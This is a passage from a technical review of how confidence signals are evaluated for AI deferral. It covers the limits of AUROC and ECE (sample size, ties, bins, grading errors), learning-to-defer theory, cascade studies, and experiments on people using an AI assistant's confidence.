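In both cases, the signal with the higher AUROC has the worse TCE, but the differences in TCE are no larger than the uncertainty from resampling. Each model had only 150 questions for fitting and 150 for testing on each dataset. If a system answers 75 questions in each set with a true error rate of 15%, chance alone produces an average gap of almost 0.05 between the two observed error rates. Several of the reported TCE values are smaller than this gap.

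The mechanism that Phillips and colleagues describe is better evidence. When all ten samples agree, semantic entropy is zero, and many of Qwen3's wrong answers scored at or near zero, as did many of its correct ones. No threshold can split a group with identical scores. If 10% of the answers in that group are wrong, the system can meet a 5% error target only by answering nothing. A few hundred pairs of tied predictions may barely lower the AUROC, yet they make every strict target unreachable. The probe helps because it gives different scores to answers within the group.

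TCE has a weakness of its own, since it counts a risk below the target as an error, as well as a risk above it. In ShiftGuard, the entropy threshold with a 5% limit had an observed risk of 2.05%, and the one with a 10% limit had an observed risk of 4.45%. Both met their limits, as a conservative bound should ensure, but they would add gaps of 0.030 and 0.056 to a TCE. For this reason, Gogulapati distinguishes between the target, the upper bound and the observed risk.

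Systems that answer nothing are an even clearer case. Phillips and colleagues assign them the model's overall error rate in place of a selective risk. For Gemma 3 4B on the hardest medical questions, six of the seven signals have a TCE of 0.657, which is close to the model's error rate of 0.827 minus the average target of 0.175. With these signals, the system found no acceptable threshold and declined every question, but the high TCE looks like a severe breach of the target. Reporting coverage and the amount by which risk exceeds the target, instead of the absolute gap, would distinguish declining every question from breaching the target.

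That excess risk would also directly measure how well a threshold transfers, which TCE does not do when the fitting and test questions come from the same dataset. With a 2% target, the smaller Qwen2-VL model would have an excess risk of 16 percentage points under severe glare.

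## Audits of the metrics themselves

An AUROC or an ECE can mislead even when it is computed correctly. Both are estimates from a limited set of predictions marked right or wrong, and both depend on choices that papers often don't report.

### How many errors an AUROC rests on

AUROC compares two groups of predictions, and its precision depends mainly on the smaller group, which is usually the errors. Hanley and McNeil published a common approximation for its standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of $A$, with $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong predictions,

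$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_w-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_c\,n_w}.$$

Here $Q_1$ is the probability that a random correct prediction has higher confidence than two random wrong ones, and $Q_2$ is the probability that two random correct predictions both have higher confidence than a random wrong one. The approximation sets them to $A/(2-A)$ and $2A^2/(1+A)$, which are 0.667 and 0.711 for an AUROC of 0.80. With 10 errors in 200 predictions, the numerator is about 13.8 and the denominator is 1,900, so the standard error is 0.085.

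| Errors | Predictions | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 0.085 | 0.63–0.97 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.084 | 0.63–0.97 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.031 | 0.74–0.86 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 0.027 | 0.75–0.85 |

Adding 1,800 correct predictions to the first row barely narrows the interval, because the estimate still depends on how the ten errors are ranked. Even with 100 errors per model, the AUROCs of two models tested on separate data have to differ by about 0.075 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

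*Resolving power* (2023) checks the formula by simulation for an AUROC of 0.65 when 1% of cases belong to the rarer class. The simulated interval is 0.596 to 0.702, and the formula gives 0.591 to 0.709. By the formula, an interval of that width requires about 100 cases of the rarer class, or 10,000 in total.

*Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) states that the formula underestimates the variance for small samples, and subtracts one from each count in the denominator. This raises the first standard error in the table from 0.085 to 0.090. The values of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ also assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores in each class. Swapping the two shapes would lower the same standard error to 0.055. Resampling the data avoids that assumption, but it cannot make up for having too few errors, as the Qwen2-VL conditions with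 a single wrong answer showed.

### Ties and sparse scores

Verbalized confidence often takes only a few values. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, an Amazon study, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to classify 872 film-review texts from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative and to state its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used eight different values and gave exactly 95 for more than half of its answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confidence also clustered on a few values, and both models still showed this pattern with reasoning turned on.

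Eight values allow very few thresholds. One threshold defers 23.6% of the texts and leaves an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. The next one up defers 39.7% and leaves 98.7%. A deployer who needs 98% accuracy therefore has to defer another 16% of the texts, because the lower threshold falls 0.1 percentage points short.

The study does not discuss one way around this, which is to answer a random selection of the cases between the two thresholds. The percentages imply that this group has about 140 answers, seven of them wrong. If the system answers 117 of them, its expected accuracy is 98% and it defers only about 26% of the texts. Random choice is hard to defend when it treats two people with equally uncertain cases differently, and the accuracy holds only on average. But this method shows that a lack of thresholds is a smaller problem than a lack of information.

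*Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) points out that counting a tie as one half in AUROC is equivalent, on average, to breaking it at random. Counting ties this way corresponds to joining neighbouring points on the ROC curve with straight lines, which is how *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) defines the empirical curve. Merdjanovska and colleagues write that the default for AUROC is stepwise instead, but steps below those lines would count ties as zero.

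Straight lines do not work for selective accuracy curves. The accuracy–rejection curve plots selective accuracy against the fraction of inputs deferred. Merdjanovska and colleagues computed the area under this curve (AUARC) both ways. Higher values are better, and each is an average over four classification datasets.

| Signal from Qwen3-32B | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps | Share of answers with one of the five most common values |
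|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Verbalized, with two candidate answers | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Verbalized, averaged over four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Token probabilities | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

Agreement among samples falls from first place to last because of a convention that accuracy equals 1 when the system defers everything. If a large group shares the highest confidence, the straight line from that group's accuracy up to 1 adds area for operating points that do not exist.

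Signal A from the earlier examples, which gives all 100 predictions a confidence of 0.90, is the extreme case. Its accuracy–rejection curve has only two points, an accuracy of 0.90 with no deferrals and 1 with everything deferred. Connecting them with a straight line gives an AUARC of 0.95, while using a step gives 0.90, the same as a random order. In the Amazon experiments, random confidence had a stepwise AUARC of 0.652. A constant signal on those predictions would score about 0.83 with a straight line, more than any real signal in the table.

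Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps, which is right for a system with a fixed threshold. Gogulapati instead assigns tied predictions their expected risk under a random order, which suits a system that must fill an exact review quota. Both methods score Signal A correctly.

Another remedy is to make the signal finer. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged the digits that the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, so a model that splits its probability between "9" and "8" for the first digit gets a confidence between the two. On SST-2 this produced 630 different values instead of eight, and the system reached 98% accuracy by deferring 28.1% of the texts. Average AUARC rose from 0.713 to 0.736, but AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. Breaking ties at random would leave the expected AUROC unchanged but still tend to raise the stepwise AUARC, so the small gain in AUROC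 better indicates how much information the digit probabilities added. The method requires access to token probabilities.

### Models with different accuracy

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues, 2020) argues, as Estienne and colleagues do, that error-detection AUROC is not comparable between models because each model makes different mistakes.

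Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, constructed an example from an image classifier's results on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They changed its least confident correct predictions into wrong ones without changing any confidence values.

| Correct predictions made wrong | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.937 | 0.0044 |
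| 20 | 95.1% | 0.942 | 0.0044 |
| 100 | 94.3% | 0.958 | 0.0046 |
| 300 | 92.3% | 0.981 | 0.0061 |

The damaged classifiers are no better than the original at any threshold, yet their AUROC rises with every step. The new errors all have low confidence, so they add pairs that the signal ranks correctly. A developer who selected models by AUROC would choose the classifier with 300 extra mistakes.

Ding and colleagues recommend AURC for comparing models, as Jaeger and colleagues do. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) takes the opposite view, that AUROC can effectively "normalize" differences in accuracy between architectures, which make other metrics less useful. A researcher who wants to know how well each model's confidence ranks its own answers can reasonably compare AUROC across models, provided that the accuracies are reported alongside it. But someone choosing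 a model to deploy needs to know how many wrong answers each would give at the planned coverage, which AUROC does not measure.

### Pooling easy and hard questions

Combining datasets can raise AUROC in a similar way. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with confidence 0.90 and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard questions with confidence 0.60 and gets 50 right. Within each set, every answer has the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

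The pooled set has 145 correct and 55 wrong answers, which make 7,975 pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. In 4,750 pairs, the correct answer comes from the easy set and the wrong one from the hard set, so the correct answer has the higher confidence. The order is reversed in 250 pairs, and the other 2,975 are ties, which count as half. The pooled AUROC is therefore (4,750 + 1,487.5) / 7,975, or 0.78, although the signal only separates the easy set from the hard one.

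That is still useful if the deployed system receives the same mixture. Deferring all the hard questions lowers the error rate from 27.5% to 5%. For a customer who sends only hard questions, the 0.78 is worthless. (Pooling can also lower AUROC, as it did for the invented model whose confidence rose on dark images.)

Agnimo and colleagues found that response length predicted hallucinations in RAGTruth, the set of responses with human hallucination labels. For Llama 2 13B, token count had an AUROC of 0.75, the best of all the signals they compared on those responses. Hallucinations appeared in 27% of the shortest fifth of responses and 85% of the longest fifth. When they split the responses into five groups by length, the average AUROC of token count within the groups was only 0.54 to 0.57, depending on the model. Some decline is inevitable, because splitting by length removes most of the variation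 in length. The dataset also mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data, so part of the 0.75 may come from differences in length between tasks.

In the same check, the probability of the whole response kept an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.75 in every length group for Mistral 7B. For both Llama models, its AUROC fell to around chance or below.

### What the bins do to ECE

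ECE compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin, so errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.90 and gets 48 right, and gives 50 others a confidence of 0.95 and gets 44 right. It is underconfident by 0.06 in the first group and overconfident by 0.07 in the second, so the average gap is 0.065. If both groups fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1, that bin has an average confidence of 0.925 and an accuracy of 0.92, so the ECE is 0.005.

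Whether they share a bin depends on which bin a value of exactly 0.90 belongs to, and programs differ. Verbalized confidence is mostly round numbers, many of which lie on the edges of ten equal bins. With only eight distinct values, it is simpler to give each value its own bin.

A full bin can also hide a few badly calibrated predictions. In the classifier that Ding and colleagues used, the bin from 0.9 to 1 had a gap of only about 0.02. But predictions with a confidence between 0.90 and 0.91 were right only half the time, and those between 0.90 and 0.96 less than 73% of the time. The bin's gap was small because most of its predictions had a confidence above 0.98 and were well calibrated.

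More bins reduce these problems but create another. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so chance differences between confidence and accuracy add up and never cancel. Take a perfectly calibrated signal with confidence values spread evenly from 0.5 to 1. Its true calibration error is 0, but the expected ECE is not:

| Predictions | 10 equal bins from 0 to 1 | 50 equal bins from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
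| 200 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.035 |

An ECE of 0.05 on 200 predictions is therefore no evidence of miscalibration for such a signal. Coarser signals have a lower floor. A perfectly calibrated signal that always reports 0.90 uses only one bin, and its expected ECE on 200 predictions is about 0.017. Comparing the two by ECE would favor the constant signal purely because of the sample size. Ashukha and colleagues note more generally that ECE is a biased estimate and that the bias may differ between models.

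They also show that the ranking of methods can depend on the bins. They used thresholded adaptive calibration error, a variant that ignores very small probabilities, uses bins with equal numbers of predictions, and checks the probabilities of all classes. Under this metric, the ranking of several ways of combining networks changed with the number of bins and with the cut-off for small probabilities. Ordinary ECE has no such cut-off, so the result applies to it only in part.

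Bins with equal numbers of predictions are the usual alternative to bins of equal width. They avoid nearly empty bins, but Ding and colleagues note that they become very wide where predictions are scarce and needlessly narrow where predictions are dense. Their method requires more predictions in narrower bins, about 41 for a bin 0.1 wide and about 164 for one 0.05 wide. For their networks, the method changed the ECE only slightly, because most predictions fell in the top bin under either scheme. It had a larger effect on the reliability diagrams and on the maximum gap in any one bin.

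### Wrong labels

Computing either metric requires knowing which predictions are correct. This is easy to check for multiple-choice questions, but for open-ended text, researchers usually use a program to judge whether an answer matches the reference.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, distinguish two kinds of grading error. If the errors have nothing to do with the confidence signal, their derivation simplifies to

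$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac12 + (a + b - 1)\left(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac12\right),$$

where $a$ is the share of answers marked correct that really are correct, and $b$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. Every signal moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so the expected ranking of signals survives as long as $a + b$ exceeds 1.

Grading mistakes can shift both metrics substantially when model errors are rare. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and a grader labels correct and wrong answers each with 95% accuracy. Half of the answers it marks wrong are then actually correct, and a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.70. For a perfectly calibrated signal whose confidence values all exceed 0.5, the measured ECE rises from 0 to 0.045.

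Santilli and colleagues call the AUROC in this case "unbiased" in their main text, but only the comparison between signals is unbiased. Even that comparison becomes less reliable, because chance can more easily reverse smaller differences. In *MCQA-Eval*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) added random noise to correctness scores and found that the ranking of the signals changed.

Grading errors are more serious when they correlate with the confidence signal. Many studies have graded answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with the reference. Its F1 version also penalises extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is the city of Paris" scores 0.2 and fails the common cut-off of 0.5. The probability of a whole answer also falls with its length. A long correct answer therefore gets both low confidence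 and a "wrong" label, so the signal appears to have detected an error.

In an invented example, a model gives ten short answers with a confidence of 0.80 and ten long answers with a confidence of 0.40, and five answers in each group are correct. Confidence depends only on length, which is unrelated to correctness here, so the AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks all the long answers as incorrect, the AUROC rises to 0.83, while the ECE worsens from 0.20 to 0.35.

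Santilli and colleagues tested eight signals with seven grading methods on four question-answering datasets and four models. Changing only the grading method changed the ranking of the signals. Answer length alone, included as a baseline, was competitive when the grader relied on word overlap or embedding similarity, but came last when a language model graded the answers. Four people graded each of 450 answers, and the language models' grades matched theirs most closely. The models tested are small and dated, but the same mechanism would affect newer ones.

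The cut-off between right and wrong answers can also change how signals rank. Liu, Lin and colleagues regraded one set of results with different cut-offs on a similarity score, and one signal based on agreement among samples could rank first or last depending on the cut-off. They suggest avoiding grading by measuring the model's confidence in each option of a multiple-choice question, as if the model had written it. This gives clean labels, but it tests confidence in answers the model might never have produced. For deferral, I would use it to supplement grading of the model's own answers.

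If a language-model grader also supplies the confidence, its blind spots can affect both the grade and the confidence. Santilli and colleagues advise checking any such grader against human judgments before using it on a new task. Agnimo and colleagues replaced their grading model with another and found that the comparison between signals still held. On long texts, the second grader found fewer hallucinations but ranked the responses by quality in much the same order. This is reassuring for AUROC but not for ECE, which Kim and Kang found is more sensitive to how strict the grader is.

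A link between length and errors does not prove that the labels are biased. People labelled the responses in RAGTruth, and a longer response has more places to go wrong. Having people grade a sample of short and long answers is the direct way to tell whether the labels are biased or longer answers contain more errors.

### Figures to report beside each metric

| Beside | Figures |
|---|---|
| Both metrics | Number of predictions and number of errors; results for each dataset as well as the pooled result; grading method, its cut-off and its agreement with people; coverage and selective risk at the intended threshold |
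| AUROC | 95% interval, or an interval for the difference when two signals cover the same predictions; number of distinct confidence values and the share of the most common one; treatment of ties; AUROC of answer length alone, for open-ended text |
| ECE | Number and type of bins, and the bin that takes values on an edge; average confidence and accuracy; histogram of confidence; ECE expected from a perfectly calibrated signal on the same sample |

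A short simulation gives the last figure. The program randomly marks each prediction correct or incorrect, with the probability of "correct" equal to the stated confidence. It then computes the ECE of these simulated outcomes with the same bins, and repeats the process a thousand times. If the real ECE lies within the range of the simulated ones, the data do not show miscalibration.

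## Studies of deferral to a second model or a person

Error-detection AUROC, ECE and the risk–coverage curve all describe only the first decision-maker. A deferred mistake is a gain only if the next decision-maker gets it right, and a deferred correct prediction becomes a loss if the next one overturns it. Chatterjee, Purver and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Errors Is Not Enough*, call the first event a correction and the second a harm. With $N$ inputs in total,

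$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{\text{corrections} - \text{harms}}{N}.$$

Suppose a system defers 20 of its 100 predictions to a second model, and 10 of those 20 are wrong. The second model corrects six of the wrong predictions but changes four of the correct ones to wrong answers, so the number of right answers rises by two. If each deferral is penalized a tenth as much as an error, the penalty for 20 deferrals cancels the gain.

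Accuracy on the 20 deferred inputs gives the same result, since the first model is right on 10 and the second on 12. Deferral improves results only if the second decision-maker is more accurate on the inputs it receives, by more than the penalty for deferring. A good confidence signal helps by selecting inputs on which the first model does badly, but the second decision-maker may do badly on them too.

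### The rule that compares both decision-makers

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) defines the system's loss as the classifier's loss on the inputs it answers plus the expert's loss on the rest. The expert can be a person or another model. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the loss for a deferral as $\alpha\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{expert wrong}] + \beta$, where $\beta$ is a fixed penalty for asking the expert.

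Let $p_1$ be the probability that the first decision-maker is right on a given input, $p_2$ the same for the second, and $k$ the price of asking. If an error costs 1, answering costs $1-p_1$ on average and deferring costs $1-p_2+k$. The system should therefore defer when

$$p_2 - p_1 > k.$$

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, study a cascade in which one model runs first and a second model, which uses more compute, takes over some inputs. They prove that the optimal rule is to defer when $p_2-p_1$ exceeds $k$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the first and second models are correct and $k$ is the penalty for deferring. Mozannar and Sontag had already proved this for $k=0$. A wrong decision increases the expected loss by the distance between $p_2-p_1$ and $k$, so mistakes on borderline inputs do little harm.

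Chow's rule uses a single deferral cost $d$, which here equals $1-p_2+k$. That cost is the same for every input only if $p_2$ is. Otherwise a threshold on the first model's confidence can defer the wrong inputs, even if the confidence is perfectly calibrated. Here is an invented first model with two possible partners:

| Inputs | First model's accuracy | Generalist's accuracy | Specialist's accuracy |
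|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 20 medium | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 20 hard | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.45 |

If the first model's confidence equals its accuracy in each group, its ECE is 0 and its error-detection AUROC is 0.80. Alone, it gets 81 of the 100 inputs right on average. Deferring the 20 least confident predictions to the generalist raises the average to 88, but deferring them to the specialist lowers it to 80. The specialist should receive the medium inputs instead, which would raise the average to 86. The first model's ECE and AUROC are the same in all these cases.

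Jitkrittum and colleagues show that the first model's confidence is enough to decide which inputs to defer if $p_1$ and $p_1-p_2$ rank inputs in the same order. A second model with constant accuracy, such as one that is always right, meets this condition. The generalist's accuracy varies, but it also meets the condition because its advantage over the first model grows from 0.03 to 0.20 to 0.35 as the first model's accuracy falls.

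### Where confidence alone failed

They tested three situations in which the condition should fail. In one, a small image classifier trained on all the ImageNet classes deferred to a larger network that specialised in dogs. The specialist's training data contained all the dog images but only 4% or 2% of the others. Confidence-based deferral sent the specialist many non-dog images, and a rule that also used the specialist's confidence did clearly better. When the second network had trained on all the images, also using its confidence made little difference.

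The second situation was label noise. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, so neither network could learn those classes. The first network had low confidence on images from those classes, and deferring them wasted calls to a second network that did no better.

In the third, some classes had 500 training images each and the others had 50, while the test set had equal numbers of each class. The larger network performed better on the rare classes, but the smaller network's confidence did not show which inputs would benefit from deferral.

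Using the second model's confidence requires running that model on every input, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the second model's advantage from the first model's class probabilities. For one version, the training label was 1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was right, and 0 otherwise. These learned rules beat the first model's confidence in all three situations, but one of them overfitted badly when the specialist's training data included 8% of the non-dog images, which made the specialist's advantage harder to predict. The networks are small and old, but the reason for the failures applies equally to newer models.

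Calibration also matters when a deferral rule compares the two models' confidence values. Suppose the first model's confidence on two inputs is 0.50 and 0.70, and the second model's is 0.70 and 0.88. The differences are 0.20 and 0.18, so the first input would be deferred first. If the second model's confidence on the second input were 0.95 instead of 0.88, its ranking of the two inputs would be unchanged, but the second input would now be deferred first. Neither model's AUROC shows whether their confidence scales are comparable. Fitting one threshold to the difference cannot fix this, so the deployer needs to recalibrate both signals or train a rule on the outcomes.

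### Training the classifier to work with an expert

Mozannar and Sontag train the classifier and the deferral rule together, because a classifier trained alone uses capacity on inputs that the expert would handle anyway. In their example, the data contain two groups and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A linear classifier fitted to both groups separates neither properly. If it is fitted only to the smaller group, it can separate that group, and the system can reach the lowest possible error.

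Their method adds one output, "defer", to the classifier's ordinary outputs. If $s_y$ is the softmax value of the true class and $s_\perp$ that of "defer", the training loss for one example is

$$-\log s_y - \mathbf{1}[\text{expert right}]\,\log s_\perp.$$

The second term rewards deferral only where the expert is right. Let $\eta_i$ be the true probability of class $i$ and $q$ the probability that the expert is right, both given what the classifier can see. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the outputs approach

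$$s_i = \frac{\eta_i}{1+q}, \qquad s_\perp = \frac{q}{1+q}.$$

The system defers when $s_\perp$ is at least as large as every class output, which is the optimal rule with $k=0$.

This changes how to compute the two metrics. If the classifier's best class has a probability of 0.90 and the expert is right with probability 0.80, the outputs are 0.50 for that class and 0.44 for deferral. The system correctly answers by itself, but its raw confidence of 0.50 looks badly underconfident. Dividing it by $1-s_\perp$ restores the 0.90, and this should be done before computing ECE or comparing confidence between inputs. By design, the classifier may also be poor on inputs that it always defers, so its accuracy and AUROC over all inputs are poor measures of the system's performance.

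### Sentiment analysis with a second encoder or a language model

Chatterjee and colleagues measured corrections and harms directly. The task was to classify a news article as negative, neutral or positive towards a named person or organisation. The first model was an encoder, a network trained to classify text. On SentiCoref, a set of Slovenian news articles, it was wrong on 20% of the 2,155 test records. The 216 records (10%) on which it was least confident contained 90 errors, an error rate of 42%.

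They sent the same 216 records to several alternatives, including a second encoder and Gemma 3 27B, a language model. The second encoder's answer either replaced the first's, or the two encoders' probabilities were averaged. Gemma received the article along with the first encoder's answer, probabilities and uncertainty scores. The main measure is Macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three sentiment classes. The fourth column is calculated from the published counts.

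| Action on the 216 records | Corrections | Harms | Correct afterwards | Change in Macro-F1, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first encoder's answer | 0 | 0 | 126 | 0 |
| Replace it with the second encoder's | 24 | 59 | 91 | −3.30 |
| Average the two encoders | 20 | 42 | 104 | −2.52 |
| Gemma, target's name hidden | 8 | 17 | 117 | +0.09 |
| Gemma, target's name shown | 11 | 9 | 128 | +0.90 |
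| Perfect correction | 90 | 0 | 216 | +9.14 |

The second encoder corrected the most errors of any real option but also introduced the most new ones. It was right on 42% of these records, while the first encoder was right on 58%, even though these were the records on which it was least confident. The best option produced two more correct answers than keeping the originals. Its gain of 0.90 points has a 95% interval from −0.28 to +2.31, so there may be no real gain.

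Macro-F1 also depends on which classes the changed answers belong to. With the name hidden, all eight of Gemma's corrections were in the two rarer classes, and 16 of its 17 harms were in the common neutral class, so accuracy fell by 0.42 percentage points while Macro-F1 rose slightly. A deployer has to decide which metric matters before calling such a change an improvement.

The same actions had different effects elsewhere. On NewsMTSC, which contains English political news, averaging two encoders corrected 25 errors and harmed 12 correct answers, a gain of 1.51 points. On both datasets, the records selected by the confidence signal included a high proportion of errors. Across all datasets and language groups except one with 15 records, the first encoder's AUROC ranged from 0.657 to 0.822 and encoder ECEs ranged from 0.030 to 0.098. These numbers contain no information about the second model,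 so a deployer cannot use them to predict whether averaging will help or harm.

Chatterjee and colleagues stress that Gemma was useful on selected records even though it performed much worse than the encoders on its own. The changes in Macro-F1 below, all measured with the target's name shown, distinguish two reasons for this.

| How Gemma was used | AspectBench, Slovenian news | SentiCoref | NewsMTSC |
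|---|---|---|---|
| On every record, without the encoder's answer | −31.98 | −10.70 | −5.46 |
| On every record, with the encoder's answer | −3.80 | +0.40 | +0.50 |
| On the least-confident 10%, with the encoder's answer | +1.23 | +0.90 | +1.28 |

Most of the improvement came from showing Gemma the first encoder's answer. Selecting uncertain records added 0.5 to 5 points. Because Gemma saw the encoder's answer, the results are not good evidence that a weak independent model helps on uncertain cases.

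### More deferral is not always better

As the system deferred more records, from 10% to 50%, the share of the first encoder's errors that it sent to the queue rose from 31% to 83%, averaged over nine datasets and language groups. The error rate among the records it kept fell in every case, so the system improved steadily as measured by the risk–coverage curve.

The final answers did not improve steadily as more records were deferred. Chatterjee and colleagues measured Gemma's effect on 18 combinations of data and prompt. On average, deferring the first 10% of records added 0.45 Macro-F1 points and produced about six more corrections than harms. Deferring the next 10% added only 0.04 points and produced more harms than corrections. Deferring 20% instead of 10% helped in seven combinations and hurt in ten. Some combinations share records, so the counts are not independent evidence, but they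 are a clear reason not to choose the deferral rate from selective risk alone.

A deployer has to choose the deferral rate and the action before seeing the test results. To imitate this, Chatterjee and colleagues used development data to compare 80 rules, each combining one of four uncertainty signals, one of four deferral rates and one of five actions. They kept the best rule only if it also improved on the first encoder in a second set of development articles, then left it unchanged for the test.

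| | SentiCoref | NewsMTSC |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen rule | Defer 30% by entropy to Gemma, name hidden | Defer 30% by low confidence to Gemma, name shown |
| Gain on the data used to choose it | 2.24 | 1.30 |
| Gain on test data (95% interval) | 1.02 (−0.53 to 2.77) | 1.71 (0.48 to 2.99) |
| Gain of the best rule in hindsight | 4.15 | 2.26 |

The hindsight values are somewhat optimistic, because picking the best of 80 results favors those that were good partly by chance. Even so, the gap on SentiCoref is large, and the actions differ only in whether Gemma saw the target's name.

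The chosen rule on SentiCoref used about 44 GPU-minutes per 1,000 records on top of the first encoder. Sending 10% of records to Gemma with the name shown used about 8 GPU-minutes and scored 0.12 points lower, a difference well within chance. On NewsMTSC, Gemma used more than 400 times as much computing time as averaging two encoders, for an uncertain advantage of 0.20 points. These running-time estimates exclude training and idle hardware. With a realistic price $k$ on each call, averaging could easily be the better choice on NewsMTSC, but it would still do harm on SentiCoref.

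The confidence signal also takes extra computation, because it came from three copies of the first encoder, each run ten times with random parts switched off. Running each copy three times instead captured nearly as many errors, or more, and was over three times as fast in a separate timing test.

Chatterjee and colleagues also tried choosing an action for each record, which is closer to the optimal rule, by training a model to estimate whether each action would be right. On SentiCoref this was worse than never deferring. On NewsMTSC it gained 1.98 points, only 0.09 more than averaging on the same records, and it needed the second encoder's output to choose an action. The optimal rule needs good estimates of both $p_1$ and $p_2$, and a few thousand development records may not be enough to learn the difference between them.

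Another problem was that a fixed threshold set to defer 30% of records on development data deferred 43% of the SentiCoref test set and 38% of the NewsMTSC test set. A team with a strict limit on reviews would have received over a quarter more cases than planned.

### People who receive advice from an AI system

A person can take over a deferred case without seeing the AI system's answer, or can see its answer and confidence on every case and decide when to follow it. In the second arrangement, the person's judgment replaces the deferral rule, so it matters how well people can use the system's confidence.

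Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with 110 participants in five groups. On each of 100 trials, a participant watched coloured dots move for three seconds, chose the most common of four colours, and rated their confidence. They then saw an AI assistant's answer and confidence and could revise their own before seeing the correct answer.

Li and Steyvers fixed each assistant's accuracy and AUROC. They also derived how accurate an ideal user would be, someone who trusts the assistant exactly when it is more likely to be right. Let $h$ be the user's own accuracy, $\theta$ the assistant's, and $z$ the distance between the assistant's confidence on correct and wrong answers, in standard deviations of its log-odds. In this model, $\text{AUROC} = \Phi(z/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the ideal user's accuracy is

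$$h\,\bigl[\theta\,\Phi(r) + (1-\theta)\,\Phi(r+z)\bigr] + \theta\,\bigl[1-\Phi(r)\bigr], \qquad r = \frac{\operatorname{logit} h - \operatorname{logit}\theta}{z} - \frac{z}{2}.$$

The first term covers cases where the assistant's confidence is too low and the user relies on their own answer. The second covers cases where the user follows the assistant and it is right. The fourth column below gives the result of applying this formula to each group's accuracy before advice.

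| Assistant's accuracy | Assistant's AUROC | Participants before advice | Ideal user, by the formula | Participants after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Better ranking raised participants' final accuracy from 0.67 to 0.78 while the assistant's accuracy was held at 0.66. Participants did significantly better with the last assistant than with the first three, although it was the least accurate of all. They performed nearly as well as the ideal user, and could in principle beat the formula, which assumes that a user is equally sure of every answer, because real people know that some trials are easier.

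Most of the gain in final accuracy came at AUROC values above those of every model in Cacioli's atlas. As AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.76, final accuracy rose by only two percentage points. Under the formula, if the user is no better than chance, the best policy is always to follow the assistant, so the assistant's AUROC makes no difference.

The experiment does not settle whether ranking matters more than calibration for people. Li and Steyvers report no calibration error for the assistants, and changing the distance between the two confidence distributions normally changes calibration too. Their formula contains no calibration term because they assume that the ideal user already knows how often the assistant is right at each confidence level. Participants could learn these rates from 100 trials with feedback, but the lawyer in the earlier example could not, because the lawyer gets no such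 feedback.

A direct test would show people the same answers with confidence scores that rank them identically but use different scales, both with and without feedback. Calibration should matter most when people get no feedback. Li and Steyvers cite several studies in which better calibration improved joint decisions, and one, by Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), that found exceptions under some conditions.

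In the perspective article *Metacognitive sensitivity*, Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) argue that ranking quality is a key to sensible trust in AI advice. They note that people often trust an AI system more when it reports high confidence, even when its information is wrong. This habit is just as much an argument for calibration.

### What users infer from a language model's text

Language models usually give people a written answer, and users have to infer confidence from the wording. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied this inference in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* and distinguished two gaps, which correspond to calibration error and error-detection AUROC. According to UC Irvine (2025), the "calibration gap" is the difference between what models know and what people think they know, and the "discrimination gap" concerns how well people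 and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

People generally overestimated how accurate the models' answers were. The usual explanations did not reflect the model's internal confidence, and rewording them to reflect it helped people judge which answers were likely to be right.

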